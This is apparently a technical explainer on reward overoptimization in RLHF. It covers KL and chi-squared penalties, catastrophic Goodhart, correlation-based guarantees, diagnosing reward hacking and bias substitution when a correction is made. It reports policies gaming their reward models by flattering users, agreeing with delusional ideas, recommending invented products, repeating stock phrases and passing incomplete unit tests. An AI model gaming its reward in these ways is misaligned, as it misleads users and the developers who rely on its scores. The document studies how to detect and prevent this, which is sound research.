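In an idealized case, stopping training early produces the same policy as adding a KL penalty. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(s·r̂), where s is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After k steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·s·r̂), which is the exact solution of penalized training with λ = 1/(k·s). Halving λ then has the same effect as training for twice as long. Real training doesn't follow these updates exactly, but Gao and colleagues found that a penalty brought no extra gold reward at a given KL divergence, which suggests that the idealized case is often close.

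A penalty can help more when training drifts for reasons unrelated to the proxy. The exact solution to the penalized objective keeps equally scored answers in their original proportions, whereas an unpenalized run can lose some of them by chance. A small penalty can also correct what another method leaves uncorrected, as it did with the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. A penalized run can settle at a fixed distance from the original model, so developers don't have to choose when to stop, although they still have to choose λ.

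The penalty's effect on gold reward depends on the failure. With independent, normally distributed noise, it only limits the gain in gold reward. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, penalized training raises gold reward by 1/λ and proxy reward by 2/λ, at a KL divergence of 1/λ². Tightening the penalty from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 cuts the gold gain from 2 to 1.

The penalty only limits the loss from wrong mode selection. In the earlier example, where mode B was overrated, no value of λ produced a gain.

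A KL penalty protects less against out-of-distribution error than it appears to, because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Raising a kind of answer from one in a million to 10% of the output adds 1.06 nats of KL divergence. If the reference policy wrote it once in a trillion answers, the divergence would be 2.44 nats, still less than that of best-of-64 sampling.

### A huge proxy reward at almost no KL

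*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows an extreme version of this weakness. If the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error rather than from true quality, these policies have no better gold reward than the reference policy.

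The construction takes all answers that score above a threshold t and raises their total share of the output to c/t, for some constant c. It keeps the proportions among those answers, and among the rest, as they were. The average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share of c/t now scores at least t. If p(t) is the original share of answers above t, the KL divergence is about

(c/t)·log(c/(t·p(t)))

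A tail is heavy if p(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In that case log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, p(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, p(t) = e^(−t). In every row, the shift raises proxy reward by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the exponential case.

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
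|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, all but one answer in a million come from the same distribution as before, so average quality has hardly changed. The training achieves nothing, but it doesn't make the model worse, as the usual rise and fall does.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. At t = 100,000, the reference policy writes an answer above the threshold once in 10^15 attempts, so a training run would have to reach such answers through smaller steps. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed λ, they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on KL, because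 once proxy reward is large, a policy under a cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

The result is much better for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The normal example, where the gold gain is 1/λ, is one such case.

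Independence matters as much as the tail, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error is zero except on answers within one unit of average quality, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, and every tail is light. But nearly all of the extreme scores belong to mediocre answers. As the threshold for accepting an answer rises, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher-quality answers within the noisy band are more likely to pass a high threshold, which pushes the average to the top of the band.)

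### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger model on the chat model's text. For the larger model on random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous.

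Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only 2.24 and was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise average reward by less than 0.03.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't explain ordinary overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is a dependence between error and quality, since answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They could not rule out that a stronger search would find heavier tails.

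In a later study, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found such tails, but only in an adversarial test. They report that common open reward models still look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a policy with a method that feeds the policy's output tokens directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt, and can find nonsense with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Ordinary training doesn't give a policy this kind of access, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how often a normal run would reach it.

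Bounding the proxy reward removes catastrophic Goodhart because no answer can have an enormous score. But it doesn't correct the ranking, so a nonsense answer ranked first stays first. Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding can introduce errors where real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

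### Penalizing large probability ratios

Penalizing the χ²-divergence, as InferenceTimePessimism does, also closes the loophole. Without the factor of ½ that InferenceTimePessimism includes, this divergence equals the coverage coefficient C(π) minus 1. It therefore depends on the average probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If an answer becomes a million times as probable, the logarithm is only about 14. In the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls toward zero while χ² rises from 100,000 to 10 million to 1 billion.

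By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise average proxy reward by at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of proxy reward under the reference policy. A cap on χ² therefore rules out catastrophic Goodhart whenever that standard deviation is finite. Best-of-n is similarly protected because it can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it is under the reference policy.

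Zhang and colleagues studied a family of measures called Rényi divergences. The family includes the KL divergence as the limiting case of order 1, and its order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). For an order a above 1, the best policy under a cap has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·max(0, r̂(y) − c)^(1/(a−1))

where c is a threshold. At order 2, the weights rise in a straight line above the threshold, as they do in InferenceTimePessimism. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a cap limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. The theorem says nothing about gold reward, which could still fall.

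One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties using a reward model whose scores were made heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, so best-of-n would be unaffected, but it lets a few extreme scores dominate training. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off.

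The comparison is biased toward the Rényi penalties. Every penalty had a weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same weight restrains the policy more. At the eighth power, the transformation also turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which makes a KL penalty with a weight of 1 very weak. A fairer test would have tuned each penalty's weight separately.

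In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) added the χ² penalty to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. DPO treats λ·log(π/π_ref) as an answer's implied reward. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to use λ·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) instead. Making an answer 1,000 times as probable as under the reference policy then requires an implied reward of about 1,007λ, compared with 6.9λ in DPO. They proved that χPO is competitive with any policy whose answers the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. This guarantee addresses missing data, but χPO does not correct preferences that annotators actually hold.

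### Guarantees from correlation

The same penalty follows from the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates positively with true reward on the reference policy's behavior, but ending up with lower true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a plateau above the starting level isn't hacking, and neither is the damage done by a score that was misleading from the start. The two-mode example is in the latter group because the worse mode has the higher score, which makes the correlation −1.

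Call the correlation ρ, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the gold reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with gold reward. No policy can raise the average remainder by more than √χ², so

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize proxy reward minus a penalty of σ·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ². The weight on √χ² is 0.6σ when the correlation ρ is 0.8 and about 0.95σ when it is 0.3. The bound holds whether the errors come from noise, incorrect scoring of one kind of answer, or missing training data, provided the reference policy gives the affected answers some probability.

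For a policy that writes single answers, the algebra also gives an update that can't lower gold reward. The update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + k·z, where z is the answer's proxy reward in standard deviations from the average and k is small enough that no factor is negative. Gold reward then rises by exactly ρ·k standard deviations, however the proxy's errors are distributed, because the correlation ρ already accounts for them. Exponential weights don't guarantee this, because they concentrate on the highest scores, where the relationship between proxy and gold reward may be quite different.

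Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on several tasks, and in tasks with many steps they also changed what the penalty measures. A standard penalty compares the actions that the trained policy and the reference policy choose in a given situation. Theirs compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. For example, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two comparisons are the same.

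The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
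| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

Any penalty is far better than none. In glucose control, most of the improvement comes from comparing visits instead of actions, and the choice between KL and χ² matters much less. In RLHF, χ² leads KL by 0.13, but the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27. The weights compared here were chosen by true reward. Developers can't choose them that way, so it is useful that χ² tended to work over a wider range of weights.

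Liu, Sun and Zheng made the guarantee tighter. They assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation ρ to the proxy, work out the worst one for a given policy, and train against that. With both rewards in standard deviations, the objective is

ρ·(proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The subtraction under the last root removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain already accounts for. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the resulting bound guarantees a gold gain of 0.8, which is the exact result for the straight-line update. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees only 0.5.

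The robust method had better worst-case reward than Laidlaw's on the tested tasks and remained competitive on true reward. Part of the worst-case advantage comes from the evaluation, which used the same worst case that the method optimizes. A broader test on traffic and pandemic control sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. The robust policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over much of that range.

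Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which uses a neural network to estimate the probability ratios. Training that network for longer improved worst-case reward without changing the objective. Choosing ρ remains difficult. The values they selected by search ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, with 0.4 for RLHF.

### Staying close to the reward model's data

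All these penalties measure distance from the reference policy, but the reward model may be reliable on answers that the reference policy rarely writes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure support in the reward model's own training data instead. They train the reward model to predict the next token of its training answers as well as the score. Let b(a | s) be the predicted probability of token a after text s. During reinforcement learning, the value of choosing a token becomes

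Q(s, a) = the usual estimate of future reward if b(a | s) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise

The policy can then move among supported tokens with no penalty for distance, but is strongly discouraged from using the others. Since a language model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, a practical version needs a probability cutoff to decide which tokens count as supported.

The method targets out-of-distribution error, and Dai and colleagues checked whether lack of support predicts such errors. They paired answers from RLHF runs with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the RLHF answer contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when it contained unsupported ones. But unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so stronger selection on errors may explain some of the difference.

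The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Gold reward kept rising with the support-based method at all three sizes, while most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and two ensembles, led to overoptimization. With the support-based method, gold reward also didn't fall at KL divergences where the KL penalty had already failed. This is the best evidence here that distance from the reference policy is a poor substitute for distance from the reward model's data.

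Like Caution, the method does not correct familiar errors, such as overrating flattery. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and say that prompts unlike the training data need further study.

Another option is to keep imitating the answers in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, begin with an imagined opponent. The opponent picks a reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well but gives the policy's answers as little reward as possible relative to some baseline answers. The policy has to do well against that choice. Under certain conditions, they proved, this contest reduces to minimizing a simple loss:

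DPO loss + η·λ·(average of −log π(y) over baseline answers y)

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating text, and η sets its strength. In practice, the baseline answers are the ones annotators preferred.

An example with three answers shows why the supervised term helps. Answers a, b and c have gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison in the data prefers a to b. The DPO loss depends on the ratio π(b)/π(a), so it reaches its minimum once b has no probability, whether the rest goes to a or to c. The supervised term favors a. Liu, Lu and colleagues note that λ in DPO only scales each training example's update to the policy, whereas the supervised term changes the update's direction.

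The measured benefits were small. On 150 test prompts per model family, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers above DPO's 56% of the time in one family and 54% in the other, with a sampling error of about 4 points. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.15% to 23.28% in one family and from 15.36% to 15.51% in the other. The new method also kept the preferred answers more probable during training than DPO did, which Liu, Lu and colleagues take as a sign of less overoptimization. But the supervised term raises that probability directly, so this is weak evidence of better quality. Training the model to imitate preferred answers also reproduces any bias in the annotators' preferences.

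### The cost of staying close

The inequality that limits a policy's average error to √χ² standard deviations of the error also limits its gain in gold reward to √χ² standard deviations of gold reward. A penalty strong enough to make every error harmless therefore leaves little room for improvement.

The drawback is greatest for rare, excellent answers. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A KL limit of 2.3 nats allows the trained policy to give that proof about 43% of the time, while a χ² limit of 9 allows it only about 10% of the time. Both limits permit a complete switch to any kind of answer that makes up a tenth of the reference policy's output. A χ² penalty gives more protection against rare errors than a KL penalty, but it also makes rare successes harder to reinforce.

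Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, observed both sides of this trade-off in mathematical reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model until its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked, then continued training with the peak model as the reference policy. KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the subsequent decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but accuracy also stopped improving. The reward was the correctness of the answer, so the decline came from poor generalization to new problems rather than errors in a learned proxy. Even so, the experiment shows that the useful range of a KL penalty can be narrow, and here no tested weight gave lasting improvement.

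Part of the problem is the direction of the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises sharply when the policy favors answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, but rises little when it abandons answers that are likely under it. If a policy drops kinds of solution that make up 30% of the reference policy's output and keeps the rest in proportion, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only 0.36 nats, while the reverse measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite. Huang, Wu and colleagues tracked both and found that stronger penalties cut KL(π ‖ π_ref) sharply but reduced KL(π_ref ‖ π) much less. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that the usual objective itself favors concentrated output.

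One alternative removes the penalty and adds one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of sampled answers, so that training keeps reinforcing solutions the model could already produce. It also adjusts the update to treat the data as a mixture of the two policies. With these changes, accuracy kept improving over longer runs. The method depends on knowing that the added answer is correct, which a program can check in mathematics. With a learned reward, the answers to preserve would have to be chosen using the flawed proxy.

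## Telling the failures apart, and whether fixing one moves the problem

Ensembles and penalties each fix some failures and leave others, so a developer who sees gold reward falling needs to know which failure is responsible. The curve of average gold reward doesn't show this. Finer measurements help, but many show how the scores changed without explaining why. Fixing one error can also change which other errors the policy exploits.

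### Sorting changes by direction

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared successive checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, from many training runs. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana recorded whether the proxy reward and a language-model judge's helpfulness score each rose or fell from one checkpoint to the next. The last column of the table counts these changes for the most aggressive setting, PPO without a KL penalty.

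| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Class | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies on top of these classes when a second judge's score moves in the opposite direction from the first.

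Reward hacking made up 14.45% of the 256 changes under aggressive training. Abahana also subtracted a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty, estimated by randomly switching off parts of its final layer and measuring how much the score varied. The share was 11.33% with a weak penalty and 10.94% with a stronger one. The 95% interval for the weak penalty's effect runs from a reduction of 9.0 percentage points to an increase of 2.7, and for the stronger one from a reduction of 9.4 to an increase of 2.3. Both intervals include zero, and Abahana did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the penalty may have had no effect.

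Chance could also explain much of the 14.45%. Both scores moved in 120 of the 256 changes. If their directions were unrelated and rises were as common as falls, each of the four combinations would occur about 30 times, give or take 5. The 37 cases of reward hacking are not far above that. Each judge scored each answer only once, so one unlucky score can misclassify a harmless change as reward hacking.

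The same problem affects two other findings. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking while the checkpoint averages showed none. The averages may mask real failures, but random variation on single prompts would produce the same pattern. Abahana also trained a model to predict reward hacking before it happened. The model ranked a future case above a non-case 82% of the time, although only a sixth of its warnings were correct. Its strongest predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high scores tend to fall on the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise, so part of the model's success probably comes from regression to the mean.

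Some of the cases are clearly real. In one, a sensible answer about tax software turned into a recommendation of two invented products, UberTax and LyftTax. The proxy reward rose while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

But even a perfectly measured class only describes a symptom. In this scheme, reward hacking would include an answer scored too high by chance, a switch to flattery and a high score for an unfamiliar format. Optimization collapse might come from an unstable training run, even if the reward model has no fault. A developer can use the classes to decide which prompts to look at, but needs other evidence to find the cause.

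### Looking for what the policy exploits

The trained policy itself is one source of such evidence. If KL-penalized training reaches its exact solution, an answer's proxy reward determines how much more probable that answer becomes, so one can infer the reward from the change in behavior. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this in *IR³* to reconstruct a reward without access to the original reward model. They trained a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a group of answers otherwise produced by the starting policy. They then split the network's score into contributions from many internal features and flagged the features that contributed unusually much to answers already known to be hacks.

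Beigi and colleagues found that this method distinguished hacked outputs from ordinary ones well. It ranked the hacked output higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the proxy reward alone. The method needs examples of the failure, so it is better for explaining a known exploit than for finding a new one.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a way to look for unknown exploits without changing the policy's weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions to raise the proxy reward. In one task, the reward favored agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The optimized instructions stated this strategy plainly, while a model trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as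 many model calls.

Instructions can get a model to flatter or sound certain, but they can hardly get it to produce a phrase that one reward model happens to overrate. The method should therefore be most useful for detecting wrong mode selection. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks with simple hacks and, in most runs, told the second model to look for them, so the method might do less well on subtler flaws.

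### How a correction can shift another bias

When a developer diagnoses and removes a reward model's preference for long answers, the fix can also change how confident or flattering the optimized policy becomes. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, calls this reward bias substitution and attributes it to correlations among these biases.

A simple model shows the mechanism. Describe each answer by a few features, and suppose that these follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the proxy reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c, KL-penalized training moves the average of the features to

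Σc/λ

Removing a weight of a on length therefore changes the average of any other feature by −(its covariance with length)·a/λ.

For example, let the features be length, confidence and accuracy, each with a variance of 1. True reward is accuracy alone, but the proxy gives all three a weight of 1. Long answers tend to hedge more, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. They also contain more correct detail, so length has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy. With λ = 1, the averages after training are:

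| | Length rewarded | Length correction applied |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy (true reward) | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The correction works as intended on length, but confidence doubles and accuracy falls. Confidence rises even though the proxy's weight on it is 1 in both columns. The reward for length had indirectly limited confidence, because long answers contain more hedging, and the correction removed that limit.

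Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of a correction by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it:

| True reward | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a class for corrections whose outcome depends on which set of answers developers used to estimate the bias. The table counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would count as contaminated. Because the comparison is with the uncorrected policy, a harmful substitution can still leave true reward higher than before training, as in the example.

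### Why tests on a fixed set of answers can't certify a fix

Developers usually judge a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of answers on which they test reward models. They might check that the correlation between reward and length has disappeared and that ranking accuracy has not fallen. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

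The proof uses one proxy, one true reward, one correction and one audit set, and combines them with four different reference policies. The proxy is the sum of length, a second bias and quality, and the correction removes length. With λ = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with the second bias | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second bias | Change in true reward | Outcome |
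|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows, because nothing it depends on has changed. The outcome depends on how the features go together in the reference policy's answers, and the audit set contains no information about that. (In the middle rows the second bias shrinks. Reversing the sign of its correlation with length would make it grow and leave the rest of the proof intact.)

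The theorem rules out certainty, but a reward model that ranks better on an audit set may still tend to train better policies. The proof also applies only when the audit answers come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows λ, weighting each answer by exp(r̂/λ) estimates what the optimized policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimization. With a coverage coefficient of 1,000, 10,000 audit answers are about as informative as 10 answers from the optimized policy.

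Ranking tests also miss changes of scale. Doubling every score doesn't change any rankings, but it has the same effect on training as halving λ. Subtracting a bias usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can seem to reduce overoptimization only because it weakened optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after the correction.

They also prove that answers from the two optimized policies, one trained with the correction and one without, are enough to identify the outcome. This follows because the outcomes are defined by the changes in true reward and in the other biases, and both can be measured on those answers. In practice, a developer has only an estimate of true reward and a list of tracked biases, so finding no substitution rules it out only for the biases on that list.

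### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an ordinary training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens of answer, with four random seeds per setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
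| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not the training itself.

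This is good evidence that a correction can succeed on the measure it targets and still lower quality, but weaker evidence about how that happens. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The pressure to be brief may have lowered accuracy directly, with the rise in confidence as a side effect. Either way, the result counts as harmful substitution, which requires only that another bias changes and true reward falls.

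Correlations among biases don't reliably predict how penalizing one will affect another. In a separate study of 14,375 answers from eight language models, Lamparth and colleagues looked at replies to people whom Reddit users judged in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty would encourage flattery, but the penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery in the training experiment.

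They also retested the published correction that subtracts a fitted length curve. On one set of chat prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But those correlations pool answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five tended to score longer answers higher. Length-adjusted win rates under best-of-n fell in two cases and rose in two others, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points.

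A survey of 30 papers on correcting such biases found none that reported enough to establish that its correction had succeeded. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve measured an improvement in the optimized policy's answers but didn't track a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure true reward under optimization. Many of these corrections may work well, but the researchers didn't collect the data that would show it. None of the 30 papers measured the optimized policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment.

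### Correcting one error at a time

The effects of two corrections add up in the normal model, but not when answers fall into distinct modes. Suppose 80% of the reference policy's answers are honest, 10% are padded and 10% are flattering, with gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy scores honest answers correctly but gives padded and flattering answers 1.3. The table shows the result of training with λ = 0.1 after a developer corrects some of the scores to match the gold rewards.

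| Scores corrected | Honest | Padded | Flattering | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 0.37 |
| Padded answers | 28.5% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 0.28 |
| Flattering answers | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.64 |
| Both | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Accurately correcting the score for padding still makes the model worse, because most of the probability that padding loses goes to flattery. Correcting for padding alone lowers gold reward by 0.09, and correcting for flattery alone raises it by 0.27, but correcting for both raises it by 0.63. A developer who tested each correction separately would therefore reject the one for padding and underestimate the one for flattery.

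The two errors in this example are separate. Each concerns a different kind of answer, and each could have come from a different fault in the preference data. But the value of correcting one depends on whether the other is still there. So even when errors have distinct causes, their remedies can interact, and a remedy that fails in one experiment may have completely removed the error it targeted.

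*HARVE* (2026) offers some evidence that reward models contain many such errors. It finds that hacking corresponds to several directions in a reward model's internal activations, and its correction removes several of them together. But a correction can only remove directions that someone has identified.

Another response is to keep correcting the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of the policy's answers every five steps and describe undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favor. A second model then checked every new answer for these habits and subtracted half a point for each one it found. On a benchmark for mental health counseling, ordinary training peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of the run. Training with the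 penalties peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the same period.

Under ordinary training, about 60% of counseling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost all the stories from a creative writing model contained the word "galactic". The list of active penalties tended to grow, because the most common habits became rarer but never disappeared. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this did not prevent hacking either. Their method only catches habits that a reader can recognize across several answers, so it suits errors between kinds of answer better than scattered errors within one kind.

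General-purpose defenses don't remove the need to know what caused the failure. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward models designed to resist hacking, including one built by averaging weights. In that setting, all three scored biased answers above unbiased ones, and PPO made the bias more common with each.

### An order of diagnosis

The first and easiest check is whether quality has really fallen. The developer should sample several answers per prompt at each checkpoint and have them scored by people, by a program that checks correctness, or by a judge from a different model family than the reward model. Otherwise, a noisy or biased judge can make quality appear to fall when it hasn't, or hide a real decline.

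The developer next checks for wrong mode selection, because this check needs the fewest labels. The developer defines the modes in advance, splits the change in gold reward into between-mode and within-mode parts, and measures the average error for each mode on randomly chosen answers. A hundred labels per mode are enough to estimate that average to within about a tenth of the errors' standard deviation. The answers have to be random because high-scoring answers tend to have positive errors in any mode.

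If the modes look fair, it makes sense to label the highest-scoring answers within each one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* supports this choice. In its simplified model of training, an answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's starting average usually gains no probability, so an error that leaves it there does little harm unless the answer was among the best. Calibration at the top of the score range then shows whether selecting on errors is only slowing progress or is lowering quality.

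Out-of-distribution error comes last because it is the most expensive to test for. The developer has to request unfamiliar answers from the reference policy, as in the earlier length example, and have them labeled.

| Measurement | Result | Failure it points to | What it could be instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on random answers, by mode | Differs between modes | Wrong mode selection | Out-of-distribution error, if the mode was rare in the training data |
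| Error on top-scoring and random answers in one mode | Much larger at the top | Within-mode exploitation | A worse kind of answer hidden inside the mode |
| Error on unselected answers with unfamiliar traits | Larger than on ordinary answers | Out-of-distribution error | A shared preference of annotators that also applies to these traits |
| Scores from reward models with different pretraining | Models disagree about the harmful answers | Errors that averaging can reduce | Any of the three failures |

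Some cases remain ambiguous after all four measurements. A bad kind of answer that is both overrated and rare in the training data counts as both wrong mode selection and out-of-distribution error, and new comparisons that include it would address both. Extreme answers of a familiar kind are too rare to show whether the reward model has made an unlucky error or has never learned to score them. Agreement between reward models is also ambiguous, because they may all share a mistake.

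The last step is to try a remedy and measure the result on the optimized policy's own answers. Testing two remedies takes four runs: with neither, with each alone, and with both. The runs should reach the same distance from the reference policy, with rewards rescaled to the same spread, so that a remedy doesn't look effective merely because it weakens the optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated reference policy.

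Best-of-n keeps the compute for these comparisons manageable, but a fix that works under best-of-n can still fail when reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that the reference policy doesn't.

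## Rewards from tests, rubrics and human approval

The three-way split describes reward models that learn from comparisons. Developers also train language models on rewards from unit tests, checklists graded by another model, and simulated environments. Some failures with these rewards are familiar, such as a grader that overrates one kind of answer. In others, the grader does exactly what its designers specified, so making it more accurate would not help.

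### Programs that pass their tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program is right on the inputs tested. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, the program passes ten randomly chosen tests 60% of the time but almost never passes 800. If the bug affects one input in 1,000, the program passes 800 tests 45% of the time.

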